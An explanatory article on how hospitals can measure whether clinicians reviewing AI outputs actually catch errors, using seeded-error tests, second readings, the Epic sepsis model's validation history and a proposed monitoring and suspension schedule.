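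Suppose the reviewers in the example handle 10,000 outputs and change 485 of them. A second reading finds that 200 of the changes corrected an error and 285 created one. The hospital also has a second clinician read 500 of the 9,515 accepted outputs, and that clinician finds 16 errors. At that rate, the reviewers missed about 304 errors among all the accepted outputs. The AI therefore made about 504 errors (5%), and reviewers caught 200 of them (40%). The interval for the catch rate is about 29% to 52%.

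This is roughly as precise as the test with 60 seeded errors and uses real errors instead, but it took 985 second readings. A hospital can save some of the work by reading only a sample of the changes.

The sample of accepted outputs should be random. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that ad hoc review by clinicians will probably miss important kinds of failure, while reviewing every message leads to fatigue and errors. A hospital can add cases from high-risk groups, but it must analyse them separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

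Second readers make mistakes too. In the protocol for a trial of a chatbot that advises patients after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, two experts independently check a random 20% of the chatbot's answers every week, and a third senior clinician settles disagreements. The protocol sets a target of 0.80 for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. If the readers agree on a share *A* of cases and would agree on a share *L* by luck,

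kappa = (*A* − *L*)/(1 − *L*)

When errors are rare, two readers will agree often even if neither can spot them. If each marks a random 5% of outputs as wrong, they will agree on 90.5% of outputs. To reach a kappa of 0.80, they have to agree on about 98%.

### Measuring the AI and the clinicians separately

Before launch, a hospital can measure the AI's error rate through silent deployment. The AI runs on current patients, and the software stores its outputs without showing them to anyone making decisions. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend this for checking local accuracy, differences between groups of patients, and the number of alerts to expect. Silent deployment can't show whether the AI improves care, because nobody acts on the outputs.

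A risk score can seem less accurate because it works. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Once doctors see the flags, they treat those patients and 15 of the 30 recover. Only 15 of the 100 flags now look correct, so the score seems half as accurate as before. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a fall in measured performance may come from the treatment, a change in the mix of patients or a real decline in the model. To tell these causes apart, a hospital would ideally randomise which patients' scores doctors see, or introduce the tool in some wards before others.

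The hospital also needs to know how often clinicians are wrong without the AI. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians with and without assistance. If unaided clinicians get 80 of the 1,000 example cases wrong, the tool is still an improvement, with 58.5 errors, even though the review step increases that number. If they get 45 wrong, patients would be better off without the tool as the hospital now uses it.

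### Planting errors fairly

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the technology adviser Neely (2026) says that any executive who relies on human oversight should seed known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. Neely goes a bit too far in adding that an organisation that can't show its reviewers catching errors doesn't have a human in the loop. Untested reviewers may be doing well, but the organisation has no grounds for assuming that they are.

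Planting an error in a current patient's record is hard to justify. If the reviewer misses the error and any software meant to intercept it fails, it could affect the patient's treatment. The reviewer may also spend ten minutes on a false problem while real patients wait. Using past cases with identifying details removed avoids most of these risks, although the hospital still has to protect the patients' privacy.

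A hospital could adapt a method from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener about the test straight after the decision. The hospital could place an old case in a reviewer's normal worklist and identify it as a test as soon as the reviewer decides. The test cases must have no connection to the systems that order drugs, book procedures or send letters.

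Unannounced tests involve some deception, so staff should know in advance that the tests will happen and who will see the results, but not the dates. The results shouldn't be used to rank individuals. In a test with ten errors, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors in the long run will catch between two and six about 90% of the time, so two equally good reviewers can easily get very different scores. Reviewers who fear punishment may also override more of the AI's outputs, in which case they would catch more errors but also override more correct outputs.

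People may work more carefully when they know they are being watched, so an announced test measures what reviewers can do better than it measures what they normally do. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors in an announced test, but second readings of their ordinary work suggest they usually catch 40%. They probably have the skill to find many of the errors they miss, so the hospital should look at time, interruptions and incentives before it buys more training. If both figures are 40%, the errors may be too hard for them. The heart-sound participants knew they were in an experiment and still followed a failing AI, so being watched doesn't guarantee a good result.

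Regular hidden tests also increase the number of errors reviewers encounter. If real errors occur once in 1,000 outputs and the hospital adds a seeded error to every 100, reviewers will encounter errors about eleven times as often as before. This may help by keeping them alert, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

The acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers approve unchanged, is the easiest figure to get from a hospital's software. Two hypothetical hospitals show why it is a poor measure of safety.

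| Per 1,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors | 10 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 9 | 10 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 5 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Wrong after review | 6 | 94 |

Hospital A has a good AI and careful reviewers, while Hospital B has a poor AI and reviewers who miss nine errors out of ten. Both accept 986 outputs and change 14, but Hospital B lets through almost 16 times as many mistakes.

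Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about how much clinicians edit AI drafts, since few edits may mean that the drafts are accurate or that clinicians barely read them. A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may perform poorly, reviewers may be suspicious of it, or doctors may like to rewrite sentences in their own style.

Researchers often ask staff how much they trust the tool, but the patient-message study showed that this doesn't solve the problem. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 studies of human-AI collaboration measured trust, and 41 of them relied mainly on self-reports.

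A sudden change in the acceptance rate is more useful than its level. If the rate rises from 95% to 99% in the month after a department loses two doctors, and the software and the mix of patients haven't changed, reviewers may have started skimming. The hospital can then check review times and order extra second readings.

### The sepsis model

Even careful reviewers can't see some failures, because the evidence is spread over thousands of patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's area under the curve was 0.63.

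The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At 0.63, the model ranks about 37 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. One reason for the gap is that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

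*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model's standard alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of alerts were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalisations that included about 70 with sepsis, the model would raise alerts in about 190. Only 23 of those alerts would be correct, and the model would miss the other 47 sepsis cases.

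A doctor who reviewed the alerts would find that about one in eight was correct. This is annoying, but it doesn't show that the model is bad, since any alarm for an uncommon condition raises many false alerts. The 47 missed cases would be much stronger evidence, but they generate no alerts, and a doctor who diagnosed one of those patients would have little reason to check the model's score.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model shows how little a reviewer can learn about a model from its alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. A doctor reading alerts would not notice the difference between that and the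 first version's 12%, yet the new model caught nearly twice as large a share of the cases. The comparison is rough because the studies counted sepsis differently, but it shows that the important difference was among the patients without alerts.

Sánchez cites the original model as a failure that went unnoticed in routine use, although clinicians can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside. Sánchez calls the failure "decay", but the model's low score in the 2021 test doesn't show that it had ever worked better there.

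Results also varied widely between hospitals. In tests of the original model, areas under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The second version did better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. If the first health system had used a threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each institution test the model locally.

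After switching to the new model, the four health systems kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version performed better at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### How much hospitals measure now

A hospital can't assume that someone else has checked its AI tool. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for monitoring after launch. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

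In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yesil claims that clinicians stop monitoring AI altogether once it launches. The article describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI afterwards.

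Yesil concludes that such monitoring was "entirely absent". That doesn't follow, because a hospital may monitor a tool without describing this in a paper, especially if researchers wrote the paper soon after launch. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so a reader can't easily check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal oversight. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments, as many as one in five deployments could have such a system and the sample might still include none. The result gives hospitals a reason to look for gaps in their own monitoring, but it is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

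*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous monitoring of Hyperscribe, an AI tool that turns recorded consultations into updates to the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases. The developers test changes to the system before releasing them and collect feedback from live use. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, so they have an interest in showing that the monitoring works. The scoring guides also test only what the AI writes, not whether the doctor who signs the note would notice a mistake.

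Hospitals that want to do more have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 relevant sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it offered limited advice on which measures and statistics to use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still lists which measurements should trigger action as a question for future research.

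### A monitoring procedure

There is no agreed standard, so a hospital has to set its own limits. It should do so before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The schedule below would suit a diagnostic tool that produces about 2,000 outputs a month. Its numbers are suggestions based on the calculations above.

| Measure | How often | When to act | Who acts first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
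| Software version, missing inputs and mix of patients | Daily, automatically | A new version, or a clear change from the usual range | Technical owner |
| Acceptance rate and review time | Weekly | A sudden rise or fall | Clinical owner |
| Blinded second reading of 100 accepted and 50 changed outputs | Monthly, with results combined each quarter | Errors after review exceed the hospital's limit | Clinical owner |
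| Seeded test with 60 errors among 600 past cases | Before launch, every six months and after major updates | *c*/*w* is below (1 − *e*)/*e* | Safety committee |
| Unaided test on comparable cases | Before launch and every year | Clinicians make fewer errors alone than with the tool | Safety committee |
| Serious errors and near misses | As they happen | One confirmed error that could recur and cause serious harm | Any clinician |

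At five minutes per case, the second readings would take about 12.5 hours a month. With 20 reviewers, the seeded test would give each reviewer 30 cases, including an average of three errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that an audit after the event may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand.

The daily checks look for changes in the data, but they don't show whether the AI has become less accurate. Dolin and colleagues argue for separate statistical tests of the two. Software can detect that patients are older than last year without knowing any diagnoses, so this check is easy to run. But the AI may still work well for older patients, and checking this requires cases with known diagnoses.

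Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a hospital runs a monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. For most warning signs, the hospital should therefore take a second sample before it withdraws anything, but it shouldn't wait if the error could seriously harm the next patient.

Someone must have the authority to act. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is unclear or exists only on paper, and examines the sepsis model as one example. To avoid this, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends named clinical and technical owners, a procedure for returning to the previous arrangement, and rules set in advance for when to recalibrate, suspend or retire a tool. The clinical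 owner should be able to suspend the tool without waiting for a committee, and ideally shouldn't be someone whose reputation depends on it.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track changes in the algorithm's behaviour while hospitals evaluate whether the clinical workflow is safe. It also warns that relying on complaints and serious incidents alone is unlikely to be enough. The hospital's contract should require the developer to announce updates in advance. The hospital should also keep a register like the one recommended in NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, which lists each tool's version, the people responsible for it and the date of its last review. If an error causes serious harm, staff can then tell the manufacturer and the authorities which version was running.

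*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a question that outside assessors can ask an organisation's leaders about what would cause them to shut the system down. For the example tool, the answer depends on how the error rates compare between the AI alone, the AI with review, and clinicians working without the AI.

If the AI with review makes more errors than the AI alone but fewer than unaided clinicians, the hospital should keep the tool and change the review. It could start by looking for a pattern in the outputs that reviewers wrongly changed. If the AI with review does worse than unaided clinicians, the hospital should suspend the tool, unless the AI is safe enough to run alone. If the problem affects only one group, such as patients over 80, the hospital can suspend the tool only for that group.

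During a suspension, the AI can keep running silently, so the hospital can test a correction on current patients without exposing them to it. Before the tool returns to use, it should also pass a new seeded test, because even good silent results don't show how reviewers will respond to it. If it fails again, or if the developer can't explain what went wrong, the hospital should withdraw it permanently.
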